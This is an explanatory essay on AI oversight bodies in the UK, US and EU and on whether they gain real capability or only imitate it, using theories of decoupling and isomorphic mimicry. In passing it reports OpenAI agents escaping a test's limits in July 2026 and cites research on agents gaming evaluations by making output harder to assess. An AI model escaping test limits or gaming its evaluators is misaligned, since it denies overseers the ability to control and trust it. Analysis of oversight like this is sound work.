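# Will AI oversight bodies gain real capability or only imitate it?

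## What are AI oversight bodies, and what must they be able to do?

AI oversight bodies are public organizations that examine advanced artificial intelligence systems on behalf of governments. The best known are the AI Security Institute in the UK, a testing center inside the US Commerce Department, and the AI Office of the European Commission. Governments created all three between November 2023 and January 2024. By then, the companies building the most advanced systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had far more money and staff than any public body in the field and knew far more about their own products.

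### The basic terms

The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies train these models on enormous quantities of text and other data. The models can then answer questions, write software or, working as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A frontier model from 2023 is now far behind the newest ones, so overseers have to keep learning how new models work.

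An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Some evaluations resemble exams, with hundreds of questions and a marking scheme. In others, testers give the model a computer and a goal, such as breaking into a simulated network, and record how far it gets. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes such tests as central to the early institutes' work, with cyber, chemical and biological misuse as typical concerns.

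In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates a model before its release, while the company can still add safeguards or hold the model back. This timing is especially important if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because nobody can recall them once others have copied them.

Developers also evaluate their own models, and many publish the results in a safety report, called a system card, when they release a new model. The system card is often the most detailed public source on a model's risks. But the developer picks the tests, runs them and writes them up, and an outsider without access to the model can do little to check the results.

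### How the bodies arose

The UK government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023 and soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 26 October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that an AI Safety Institute would succeed it, and the institute opened on 2 November, at the close of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Its job was narrower than the taskforce's. It took over safety research and evaluations, while the science department kept the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening the UK's position in the technology (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He told a parliamentary committee by letter that the new name better matched the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious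 crime (Kyle, 2025).

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same month as the UK, after an executive order on AI by President Biden. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI still evaluates national security risks. Its mandate also includes assessing foreign AI systems and guarding against "burdensome" regulation of American technology abroad.

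The center was renamed a second time after President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Agencies were to write "Super Intelligence" instead in their correspondence, websites and reports (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Within a month the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name is poor evidence of a new function, because the mandate on the center's page repeats the 2025 text almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI" (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

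The European Commission set up the AI Office through a January 2024 decision to carry out the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, and in particular its rules on general-purpose models. Japan, Canada, Singapore and other countries have since founded institutes roughly modelled on Britain's. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to form a network.

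### Institutes and regulators

An AI safety institute is a government technical body that evaluates advanced AI, usually without the power to compel companies. A regulator can demand documents, order changes and impose penalties. IAPS lists the lack of regulatory powers among the defining features of the first institutes, in the UK, the US and Japan. A company may be more willing to show an unfinished model to scientists who cannot fine it, but it can also refuse.

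| Body | Founded | Parent department | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None to compel companies |
| US center | November 2023 | Commerce Department, through NIST | None to compel companies |
| AI Office | January 2024 | European Commission, Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology | Can require information and access to models, and apply sanctions |

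The UK entry for parent department follows the AI Security Institute's own website. Ministerial responsibility has moved since the institute was founded. By September 2026, when a House of Commons committee addressed its letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) to the AI minister, his post was in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

The legal column may change too. In October 2026 the British government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever in the world they are. In Washington, a bill whose text the House Science Committee (2026) posted in June would establish an AI center within NIST by statute.

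### The five oversight tasks

To oversee a frontier model, a public body must get access to the model and information about it, test it, judge what the results mean, act on that judgment, and learn from errors. Each task depends on the ones before it, but can fail even when they succeed.

Access to models was the first requirement to cause trouble. A House of Commons committee said, in a statement carried by WiredGov in May 2024, that the Bletchley summit had produced an agreement that developers would submit new models to the UK institute. The same committee found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-deployment testing, Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*, and it wanted the next government to name the developers that had refused. Access also varies in kind. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes black-box access, in which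 testers see only a model's inputs and outputs, from white-box access to its inner workings. It also separates access before and after tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behavior, including which requests it refuses. Testers who see only the tuned model can count its refusals, but they learn less about what it could do for someone who had removed its safeguards.

The institutes' longest public record is in testing. The AI Security Institute, for example, compared the hacking abilities of leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with those of closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Such testing requires people who can design hard tasks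 and run many models under comparable conditions. But testing open-weight models doesn't require anyone's permission, so a good record on them is weak evidence that a body could examine an unreleased model if its developer objected.

Judging is harder to see from outside and easy to confuse with testing. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a case where the two differ. Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, worked with the US center on a 600-question chemistry test on subjects that could be used for good or harm. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, with the best reaching about 67%. Models often recognized that a question might be dangerous and answered it anyway.

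Whether 67% is alarming depends on what a novice could achieve without the model, whether the errors fall on the steps that matter, and how much added risk is too much. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that government had to analyze the results and make the policy decisions. He also noted that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, which is why Scale kept these questions out of circulation. Anyone judging the results must therefore also decide whether to believe the score.

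The fourth task is to act. On 12 October 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." He could only appeal to them because the UK had no frontier AI law to enforce this, whereas the AI Office can back a comparable demand with sanctions. Oversight bodies can also act in softer ways. According to NIST, the US center has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI. A company whose system did poorly in one could in principle lose a customer.

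An oversight body can learn from errors only if someone reports them. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test, and in September the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the minister for an update on that and other matters. British law did not require AI companies to report such events. In October the Cabinet Office announced that the government would look at how to identify and report "near misses", incidents that could have caused serious harm but did not. If an overseer hears of failures only when a company volunteers them or a journalist finds out, it has trouble comparing its earlier judgments with what models went on to do, and it may have passed a model that later did what the tests had suggested it could not.

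Strength in one task says little about the others, and the UK shows this best. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised the UK institute as an internationally recognized center of expertise in testing, and went on to list ten gaps in the country's arrangements. They fall all along the chain:

- Access has no statutory basis, and whistleblowers, through whom information sometimes leaves a company, have too little protection.
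- Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims as a matter of course.
- Definitions of acceptable harm are missing, so there is no agreed line that a test result could cross.
- The government cannot restrict or halt a deployment, and controls on how companies use models internally before release are insufficient.
- Incident reporting is not mandatory.

The AI Office, by contrast, starts with legal powers to obtain access and impose sanctions. Those powers are not evidence that its staff can interpret what a company hands over.

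### Skill, authority, access and independence

Discussions of oversight often conflate several things that a body can have or lack separately, including technical skill, legal authority and access. Technical skill is knowing how to build a sound evaluation and when to distrust one. Legal authority is the right to demand or forbid actions. Access is what the body's staff actually get to see, and a body can have it without authority. The UK institute has tested more than 30 models, according to Narayan (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence*, entirely through voluntary collaboration. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute highly effective but warn that its access, which depends on the companies' goodwill, has been under threat.

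Independence is the freedom to reach and report findings that a powerful company or government would rather not hear. IAPS notes that critics of the first institutes worry that a close and productive relationship with industry might affect their impartiality. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that two former officials said the US center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had also stopped publishing its research. Some critics fear that findings could be altered or muted, while others think closeness to the president could bring the center prominence and money. Both could be right, but secrecy makes it difficult to tell. For example, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026 and had still not released it when CBS News'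 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

### Gaining and imitating

Oversight capability here means a public body's ability to carry out the five tasks in practice, as distinct from its legal powers or budget. A body gains capability when it becomes able to do something it could not do before, and remains able to do it even if key staff leave, a minister loses interest or a company stops cooperating. Capability shows most clearly when the body and a company disagree. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". When the two sides agree, a strong overseer and a weak one can look much the same from outside, because the company does what it was already going to do.

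An oversight body imitates capability when it acquires the visible features of a competent overseer, such as a mandate, a set of tests, signed agreements and regular reports, but companies make the same decisions about dangerous models as they would have made without it. A body that lacks capability is not necessarily imitating it. A research institute that openly has no power to stop a release is not pretending to have that power, and a two-year-old office may simply be unfinished. The danger is that ministers, companies or the public will take the visible features as assurance that someone is doing the work. A body may be getting better at testing while its power to act exists only on paper, so each body has to be assessed separately on each task.

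## How can an organization look capable without being so?

In the 1970s the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan tried to explain why schools, hospitals and government departments kept adding offices, procedures and job titles without evidence that these improved the work. They argued that an organization wins support by having the features people expect of a competent one, whether or not those features improve its work. About thirty years later, development researchers used the idea to explain why many poor countries had modern laws and ministries but could not get teachers to turn up at school.

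### Structure as ceremony

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organization's formal structure from what its staff actually do. The formal structure is the chart of departments and positions, plus the goals and policies that link them. The standard theory, which goes back to Max Weber, held that formal structure spread because it was the most effective way to coordinate complicated work. But researchers who watched organizations closely kept finding that staff broke rules, managers didn't carry out decisions, and inspections were too vague to coordinate anything. If formal structure has so little effect on the work, efficiency can't be the whole reason it spread.

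Meyer and Rowan proposed that organizations also build structure to gain legitimacy, meaning acceptance by outsiders as proper and trustworthy. They called the beliefs behind this "myths", meaning beliefs that some structure is the rational way to reach a purpose, so widely shared that no single organization can safely ignore them. A myth may be correct, and a safety department may well prevent accidents. But a firm gets credit for having the department before anyone knows whether it does, and a firm without one looks negligent to insurers and courts. Economic forecasts can work the same way. Perhaps nobody reads or believes them, yet they reassure investors, and if the plan fails, the managers can show that they followed prudent procedures.

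Structures that an organization adopts to satisfy outsiders often interfere with its work. A mandated curriculum, for example, may not suit the pupils. Meyer and Rowan considered several responses to this problem and found drawbacks in all of them. An organization that refuses to adopt the expected structures loses support. If it follows them rigidly and shuts outsiders out, people soon notice that it can't manage its external relations. If it openly admits the mismatch, it undermines its own standing, and if it promises reform, it concedes that its present structure is no good.

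Organizations tend instead to keep the formal structure and let the work depart from it. This is decoupling, a lasting gap between an organization's formal rules and what its staff do, or between what they do and the intended result. Managers delegate the work to professionals and don't check it closely. Goals shift from results to categories, so hospitals aim to treat patients and schools to produce graduates, whether or not the patients are cured or the graduates have learned much. Performance data disappear, and inspections continue only as ceremonies.

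Decoupling lasts only if people refrain from checking. Meyer and Rowan described a "logic of confidence" in which managers and staff assume that everyone is competent and acting in good faith. Serious evaluation undermines that assumption, so organizations that depend on appearances try to minimize evaluation. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments cooperate by accepting credentials and vague goals at face value, because this gives them a more stable relationship with the organization than inspection would.

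Decoupling doesn't require anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan called such confidence "in no way fraudulent", and they thought that staff who believed in their organization often worked hard behind the scenes to get good results. They took no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse overall. Decoupling means only that outsiders can't tell from an organization's structure how well or badly it performs.

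How far an organization can rely on appearances depends largely on whether outsiders can judge what it produces. A customer or a government inspector can examine a car and find it defective, but outsiders have much more trouble judging a high school by its graduates. Meyer and Rowan added that this is partly a matter of choice, since an organization and its audience can make the work easier or harder to check. American schools, for example, once gave fairly specific training, which people judged by strict criteria, but later moved to loosely defined services, which people judged by certificates.

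Meyer and Rowan proposed experiments to test this theory, such as seeing whether banks would lend more to firms whose plans included economic projections, but they did not run them.

### Why organizations copy one another

A few years later, DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organizations in the same field become so similar. The iron cage is Weber's image of bureaucracy as a means of control so effective that it could not be undone once in place. Weber saw competition as a driving force behind bureaucracy's spread, but DiMaggio and Powell thought the state and the professions had since taken over that role. They called the resulting similarity "isomorphism".

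DiMaggio and Powell described three pressures that make organizations resemble one another. Coercive pressure comes from those on whom an organization depends, such as a government that writes a mandate or a funder that sets conditions. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, when managers who don't know what works copy an organization that seems successful. Normative pressure comes through the professions, whose members learn the same methods in the same schools and carry them from one employer to the next. The theory implies more copying where organizations rely on a single source of money, have vague goals, understand their technology poorly, and hire from one profession. DiMaggio and Powell found it paradoxical that managers who try to change their own organizations end up making them more alike.

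Copying doesn't always lead to decoupling. According to *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling*, a review of the research that followed, the theory predicts decoupling when outsiders' expectations conflict with the demands of the work or with one another. A hospital that copies another hospital's handwashing routine may improve its hygiene.

### Form and function in Indian schools

In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) applied these ideas to state capability in poor countries. State capability is roughly a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do. They used the term isomorphic mimicry for adopting the outward form of a successful organization instead of its function.

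One of their cases is rural primary schooling in India. In 1996 a survey of schools in selected states, led by the economist Jean Drèze, put teacher absence at 48 percent. The national government responded in 2001 with Sarva Shiksha Abhiyan, a program that expanded school budgets and paid for better buildings, more teachers and more training. Enrollment rose, and many people regarded the program as a major success. When researchers returned in 2008, many schools were in better condition, but teacher absence was again 48 percent. A separate survey that tracks children's learning by district found no systematic gain in basic reading and mathematics.

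The 2008 absence figure was very preliminary when Pritchett and colleagues cited it, and the survey covered only some states, so the exact match should not carry much weight. The program probably also did some good, since a larger teaching force with the same absence rate has more teachers at work. Still, the case illustrates the difference between form and function. Officials could count classrooms, posts and training courses, and these grew. But whether teachers turned up and children learned to read depended on millions of daily encounters that nobody in the capital could see.

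Both kinds of decoupling appear here. Teacher absence is a gap between the rules and what staff do. When children attend a better-equipped school and still can't read, the gap is between what staff do and the intended result. This second gap is harder to detect because it takes a test of the children to find it, whereas any visitor can notice that a teacher is missing.

### Why copying can be the safest strategy

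To explain such cases, Pritchett and colleagues distinguish agents, organizations and systems. Agents are the leaders, managers and front-line workers in organizations such as ministries, firms and charities. The system is the wider political and administrative setting, which largely determines what gets an organization money and approval.

Systems influence organizations and their staff more than the reverse. Some systems judge a new way of working by whether it achieves more, so an organization has to show results to earn legitimacy. Others judge it by whether it fits the agreed agenda, which lets an organization gain legitimacy by pointing to a policy that has worked elsewhere, ideally one that international experts have declared a "global best practice". When legitimacy depends on results, leaders have reason to let front-line staff adapt their work to the person they are serving. When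 it depends on conformity, staff do best to follow the rules, and they follow them more rigidly as conditions get worse.

Pritchett and colleagues argue that mimicry can be the optimal strategy for a public organization and its leaders. Suppose the head of a school district has only enough time and money this year either to build classrooms, which the ministry counts, or to confront absent teachers, which makes enemies and appears in no statistic. If the confrontation fails, she has departed from accepted practice and has nothing to show for it, and if it succeeds, her superiors may never find out. She doesn't have to be lazy or corrupt to choose the classrooms, because she is almost certain to be rewarded for them, while any reward for improving attendance depends on someone noticing.

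They contrast this with a market, where customers can reward something that experts dismiss. In the 1980s, engineers at the best computer firms regarded the personal computer as a toy for hobbyists, but customers bought it anyway. When the state has a monopoly, as it does on policing, people can't switch to a competitor, so someone other than the customer must recognize what works, and often nobody can.

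### How a capability trap holds

An organization is in a capability trap when it survives, and even collects rewards, without becoming able to do its job. One might expect repeated failure to end this. But officials and donors have several sensible-looking responses to failure, and Pritchett and colleagues explain how each can leave the trap in place:

- **A better policy.** The new policy may be superior on paper, but the same organization has to carry it out, and some years later it fails again.
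- **Training.** Staff nearly always do lack skills, so training is easy to justify. It achieves little if the organization is under too much strain to use what they have learned.
- **A protected project.** Donors set up a separate unit with its own money and staff. The project succeeds at a cost that the government could not afford everywhere, and the ministry around it stays as it was.
- **More money.** The policy and the organization chart match those of a country where they work, so a shortage of funds looks like the only explanation left.

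All of these produce activity that donors can report at the end of the year. A country can therefore build up a long record of reform while its schools or courts work no better than before.

To show how slow progress has been, Pritchett and colleagues calculated how long a country would need to reach Singapore's level of state capability. They took a World Bank index of government effectiveness for 2008 and rescaled it so that Somalia, the lowest, scored 1 and Singapore scored 10. They assumed that each country had started at Somalia's level on gaining independence. The yearly gain is then

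(current score − 1) ÷ years since independence

and the time still needed is

(10 − current score) ÷ yearly gain.

Myanmar became independent in 1948 and had gained 1.5 points in 60 years, or 0.025 points a year, to reach a score of 2.5. At that rate, it would need another 300 years to gain the remaining 7.5 points. Averaged over three indexes, the fifteen weakest countries would need 672 years, and the next fifteen or so would need 209.

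The formula's assumption about the starting point makes its estimates too low for countries that already had a working administration at independence, because they have gained less since then than it assumes. The estimates also vary with the index used. Myanmar's 300 years become 750 on one of the other indexes. The formula also gives longer estimates for older states, so a country with Myanmar's score but 200 years of independence would need 1,000 years. Because a country can stagnate for decades and then improve quickly, the estimates are poor forecasts. They are better for expressing how little some states have gained since independence.

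Pritchett and colleagues also looked at yearly ratings of bureaucratic quality and corruption, and the median country had not improved on either. Their *Building State Capability* (2017) repeated the exercise with newer data on 102 developing countries. It classed 49 as having weak or very weak state capability, and 36 of those had been getting worse in recent decades. Of the 13 that were improving, only three would reach a high level within ninety years at their current pace.

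### Too much weight, too soon

Mimicry encourages premature load bearing, which means giving a young organization tasks beyond its strength. Once a ministry has the laws and organization chart of its Danish counterpart, politicians and donors start to expect Danish results. The staff can't deliver them, so either the work visibly collapses or the staff follow procedures and report that they have done so, instead of producing results. A collapse discredits the reform and drives away its political supporters. In both cases, the staff lose the chance to learn on smaller tasks that they might have managed. The usual responses to failure, such as a more ambitious policy, then give the organization even more to do.

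After Mozambique reformed its public finances, it ranked above every African country except South Africa and Mauritius on donors' criteria. It had new laws, exemplary budget documents and a state-of-the-art information system. But officials in the spending ministries said that they lacked the management skills the new arrangements required, and that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed. In the Solomon Islands, an international mission paid millions of dollars for a modern courthouse. The court used it twice in the first year, while magistrates seldom visited and the backlog of 800 cases grew.

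One weakness of the concept is that nobody can say in advance which load is too heavy without a measure of the organization's strength. Any load can then easily be called premature once the organization has failed under it. The concept still usefully predicts that extra duties should make a weak body's real work worse, even if they come with money and prestige.

### Evidence on laws and practice

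Pritchett and colleagues picked their cases from countries and sectors they knew well, so broader data matter more. The most detailed are in *How Far Have Public Financial Management Reforms Come in Africa?* (2010) by Matt Andrews, who also co-wrote *Looking Like a State*. He used assessments of how 31 African governments manage public money, in which each government was graded from A to D on more than 70 items. He converted the grades into scores from 4 to 1, then sorted the items by whether they concerned drawing up the budget or carrying it out, whether they concerned laws and procedures or actual practice, and whether a few central officials or many scattered ones had to act.

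Governments scored lower on practice than on laws and procedures, and the difference was statistically significant. The highest-scoring items, which concerned laws and procedures for drawing up the budget and involved only a few central officials, averaged just over 2.5 on a four-point scale. The lowest-scoring items, which concerned practice in carrying out the budget and involved many scattered officials, averaged 1.9. Because the two groups also differed in the stage of budgeting and the officials involved, only part of this moderate gap reflects laws versus practice. The typical government in the sample had middling laws and somewhat worse practice, a smaller gap than the word "mimicry" suggests.

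Public Finance Focus' *Out of Africa* (2013) reported that about 90 percent of African countries scored lower on implementing laws than on passing them. The exceptions included the Gambia, the Seychelles and Ethiopia, where implementation was stronger than the laws. In Mozambique, items on legal form averaged a B, while items on practice averaged a C.

These grades may understate the problem. Andrews notes that a higher score means a government looks more like "international good practice", so even the items on practice partly measure resemblance. But passing a law is quicker than changing the habits of thousands of officials, and that alone would produce a gap between law and practice. Andrews also tested statistically whether the desire for legitimacy explained the pattern in 31 African countries. PEFA's *Isomorphism and the Limits to African Public Financial Management Reform*, a summary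 by the program behind the grading method, reports that he found "some validity" in the theory.

In a later book, *The Limits of Institutional Reform in Development*, Andrews argued that many governments adopt reforms as short-term signals that win them outside support. He described the typical outcome: "Governments look better after reform but often are not better." The incentive to adopt such reforms is large. Fewer than 1 percent of World Bank projects before 1980 included reforms of public institutions, while projects likely to include them made up 65 percent of the total between 2000 and 2010.

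One of Andrews's examples is Georgia, which cut taxes and regulations from 2004 and won a World Bank award in 2008 as the most improved business reformer. It ranked 5th in the world for ease of doing business but 115th of 133 countries for competition within its own market, and employment stagnated between 2004 and 2008. Georgia differs slightly from the Indian schools, because Andrews accepts that regulation may really have become lighter, but the local business growth that the reform was supposed to produce didn't follow.

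If governments reform in order to be seen reforming, someone must be rewarding the appearance. Buntaine, Parks and Buch (2017), in *Aiming at the Wrong Targets*, looked for the source of that reward in the targets that development projects set. One of them explains the mechanism in *Why developing countries get stuck with weak institutions*, a Brookings summary for a general audience. Countries that qualify for grants or cheap loans have to meet performance targets to get the money, so they prefer targets they are sure to meet, such as setting up a court, to targets that depend on whether the court solves the problem it was meant to solve. The development organizations encourage such choices. Both sides can then declare success, and the published record shows a project that did what it promised. Because the targets are chosen before the work begins, form can take priority over function even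 if everyone later reports honestly.

Organizations with identical rules can perform very differently. *Building State Capability* describes an experiment in which researchers sent ten deliberately misaddressed letters to each of 159 countries. All had signed an international convention that requires them to return undeliverable letters within thirty days. The researchers counted how many came back within ninety. El Salvador and the Czech Republic returned all ten, while twenty-five countries returned none. In the poorest quarter of countries, the average was less than one in ten. Policy can't explain these differences, since it was the same everywhere. But the experiment doesn't show that the weak post offices were imitating capable ones, because a post office with no money for trucks would also fail to return letters.

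### Is copying a first step?

A new organization usually gets its name, mandate and staff before it can do much, so a gap between form and function may only mean that it is new. Terence Wood made a related objection in Devpolicy's *Isomorphic mimicry* (2011), pointing out that health and education had improved in most of the poorest countries, even where measures of government quality had not changed. He suggested that copied institutions might not bring good government but might let states govern well enough for some progress.

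Andrews' African data give this objection some support. He ranked the 31 governments in five "leagues". Countries in the middle league were improving their laws, budget preparation and central agencies. Those in the top league already had these, and were now improving practice and the work done by many scattered officials. Governments that had been committed to reform for longer also performed better. Governments therefore seem to acquire the form first and the function later.

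But the assessments compare different countries at about the same time rather than following each country as it improves. Countries in the top league also had faster growth, more stability and more revenue of their own, and any of these could have improved practice whether or not the laws came first. Andrews suspected that the usual reforms could deliver better laws and stronger central agencies but then stop producing improvements. The idea that form generally develops into function is also hard to reconcile with the 36 weak states that have been getting worse.

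The standard form isn't always necessary either. Pritchett and colleagues point to the Netherlands, where the state funds students to attend a school of their choice rather than running schools through a large central ministry, and students do about as well as the rich-country average or slightly better. They also accept that copying is the right approach when one technical solution works everywhere, as with a vaccine.

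So the objection holds against hasty judgments, because a gap in an organization's first year or two is weak evidence that the gap will last. The evidence of a trap is much stronger if the gap stays the same size for several years while the organization keeps adding offices and publications.

### Does the concept explain too much?

An observer can call an agency's reform mimicry if the agency fails and genuine if it succeeds. Used this way, the concept of mimicry can't be proved wrong and explains nothing. Schneiberg and Clemens note a related problem in sociology, where explanations based on taken-for-granted models and explanations based on calculated self-interest may be impossible to tell apart in data. A ministry that copies a foreign law because its officials can't imagine an alternative leaves much the same records as one that copies it to obtain a loan. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional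 Isomorphism Revisited*, adds that thirty years of research had concentrated on organizations becoming alike and neglected those that grew apart, a focus that makes researchers more likely to find copying.

The theory can be tested if people use it to make predictions before they know how an organization has performed. It implies that visible features will improve faster than hidden ones, that the gap will be widest where outsiders can't judge results, and that the organization will resist having its performance measured. Andrews' finding that laws are ahead of practice fits the first prediction, but this could also be because laws are quicker to change.

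Extra money can help show whether an agency is failing because it is poor or because it gets by on looking capable. It should improve a poor agency's core work, but if the problem is mimicry, it should mostly improve appearances. The Indian schools therefore support the theory better than the lost letters do. The money arrived and the buildings improved, but on the preliminary figures the teachers were absent as often as before. One case with uncertain numbers isn't enough to settle the matter, and teachers' unions or local politicians could have produced the same outcome by blocking any attempt at discipline. Lack of money, lack of skill and organized opposition should all be considered before mimicry as explanations for a weak agency.

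### Does it apply to rich states?

*Looking Like a State* is about countries that depend on aid, but the best-known AI oversight bodies are in some of the richest places in the world. The paper's arithmetic plainly doesn't apply to them, because it rates whole states on a scale from Somalia to Singapore and doesn't measure a single new agency in a state that already collects taxes and runs courts. Such an agency can hire trained people, borrow methods from its neighbors and call on auditors. Even in poor countries, as Wood pointed out, some departments work much better than others, so a national average is a weak guide to any one of them.

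The older part of the theory, however, came from rich countries. Meyer and Rowan wrote about American schools, hospitals and businesses, and expected ceremonial structure to increase as societies modernized. One of their examples was a large defense contractor that may get paid for following agreed procedures even if the product doesn't work. Another was the federal government, which was keen to evaluate social programs run by states and cities but usually didn't evaluate those it fully controlled. The mail experiment also gives a rough check. In the richest quarter of countries, on average six in ten letters came back within ninety days, though the rules allow only thirty. That is far better than in poor countries but well short of what these governments had promised.

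Some parts of the mechanism need donors, or someone very like them. These include reforms meant as a signal to win foreign money, the bargaining over loan targets that Buntaine and colleagues describe, and protected projects that succeed while the ministry around them stays weak. Donors also make copying worse by bringing in templates from countries with different staff, politics and resources. A legislature in a rich state can also fund an agency for its appearance, but its members and their voters live with the consequences if the agency fails, while a foreign donor mostly doesn't. Legislators and voters therefore have a stronger reason to correct the failure, provided they can see it.

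Premature load bearing requires only someone with the power to assign duties. A parliament can cause it as easily as a donor can, by giving a two-year-old agency another task after each scandal. A capability trap requires funding that continues regardless of performance, which an ordinary annual budget can provide.

The remaining parts don't require a funder that sets conditions. Managers who face an unfamiliar technology will copy a respected organization on their own initiative, and professionals will bring the same methods to every employer. Legitimacy through resemblance, decoupling, the logic of confidence and the avoidance of evaluation all depend on an audience that can't see how well the work is going. Wealth doesn't make the work easier to see, and technical complexity can make it harder. Anyone can test a postal service by mailing a letter to a wrong address and seeing whether it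 comes back, but an agency that exists to prevent rare disasters, as AI oversight bodies partly do, may go for years without a public success or failure. Until then, outsiders have little to judge it by except its structure.

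## How can real oversight capability be told from compliance theater?

Compliance theater is oversight that produces documents and reassurance but could not detect or stop a serious problem. To tell it from real capability, an outsider needs tests on which capable and incapable offices would probably get different results. The easiest figures to collect, such as the number of staff or evaluations, are poor tests because both kinds of office can produce them.

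### Why counts mislead

Some counts measure inputs, such as money, staff and computing power, while others measure outputs, such as reports, agreements and evaluations. Inputs matter up to a point, because a body with no engineers can't test a model. Outputs are harder to interpret, because fifty evaluations might be original investigations or reruns of tests the developers had already done.

In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. The auditors usually couldn't judge the medicine or the teaching, so they checked whether each organization had a system for controlling its own quality. Organizations responded by building systems that left a trail for auditors to follow. An audit could then reassure everyone whether or not patients got better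 care. After a scandal, people tended to blame the particular auditor and ask for more auditing.

An AI oversight body that can't examine a model may only check that the company has a safety framework, a risk committee and a signed system card. All three can be in order even if the model is dangerous. Such checks have some value, since a company that keeps no record of incidents can't learn from them, but they become compliance theater when nobody compares the paperwork with the model.

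Maltby, in *There is no such thing as audit society*, acknowledges that Power's terms spread beyond accounting into the social sciences and serious journalism, but disputes the idea behind them. The terms' popularity doesn't prove that most audits are rituals. Plenty of audits catch fraud, so anyone who calls a particular audit a ritual needs evidence about that audit.

Counts become even less reliable once people are rewarded for raising them. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse when officials used them for control. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later generalized this into what people now call Goodhart's law, which says that a measure is no longer a good one once it becomes a target. If a minister asks an institute to report how many models it has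 tested, its staff can spend a month on one model that they suspect has a hidden problem, or run a standard set of questions on ten. They could choose the second option in good faith, and it would raise the count but make a serious discovery less likely.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), a paper about AI agents, distinguishes shifting effort toward whatever the evaluator measures from a more damaging kind of gaming, in which the agent makes its output harder to evaluate at all. The paper offers only conjectures about the second kind, but government offices do something similar when they write that a model "may pose some risk in certain circumstances", because no later event can prove that statement wrong.

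Scorecards that compare countries have a related weakness because they are based largely on published documents. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) includes a scale for an oversight body's resources and expertise. A policy that mentions neither scores low. To score high, it has to specify dedicated funding and require technical, ethical and legal expertise, which a government could do before hiring anyone.

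A larger exercise, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), rated 24 countries on 22 indicators using public information up to August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organization but weaker in technical evaluation and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Like Andrews' African data, this fits the theory of isomorphic mimicry but doesn't prove it. Because the ratings cover publicly verifiable arrangements, a country that tested models well in secret would get little credit.

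### What official assessors measure

Governments were assessing their regulators long before they had AI institutes. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, reviews regulators of energy, water, transport and communications. According to its *Performance of regulators*, reviewers examine whether funding and staff match the regulator's objectives and whether its internal processes support its performance. They also look for systematic assessments of the regulated companies' performance and the effects of the regulator's decisions, and check whether the regulator uses these measurements properly.

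The OECD acknowledges that it is hard to decide what to measure and to work out whether the regulator or something else caused a result. Many regulators publish little that would help. In the OECD's 2018 data, 78 percent of regulators collected information on the quality of their regulatory process and 57 percent published it.

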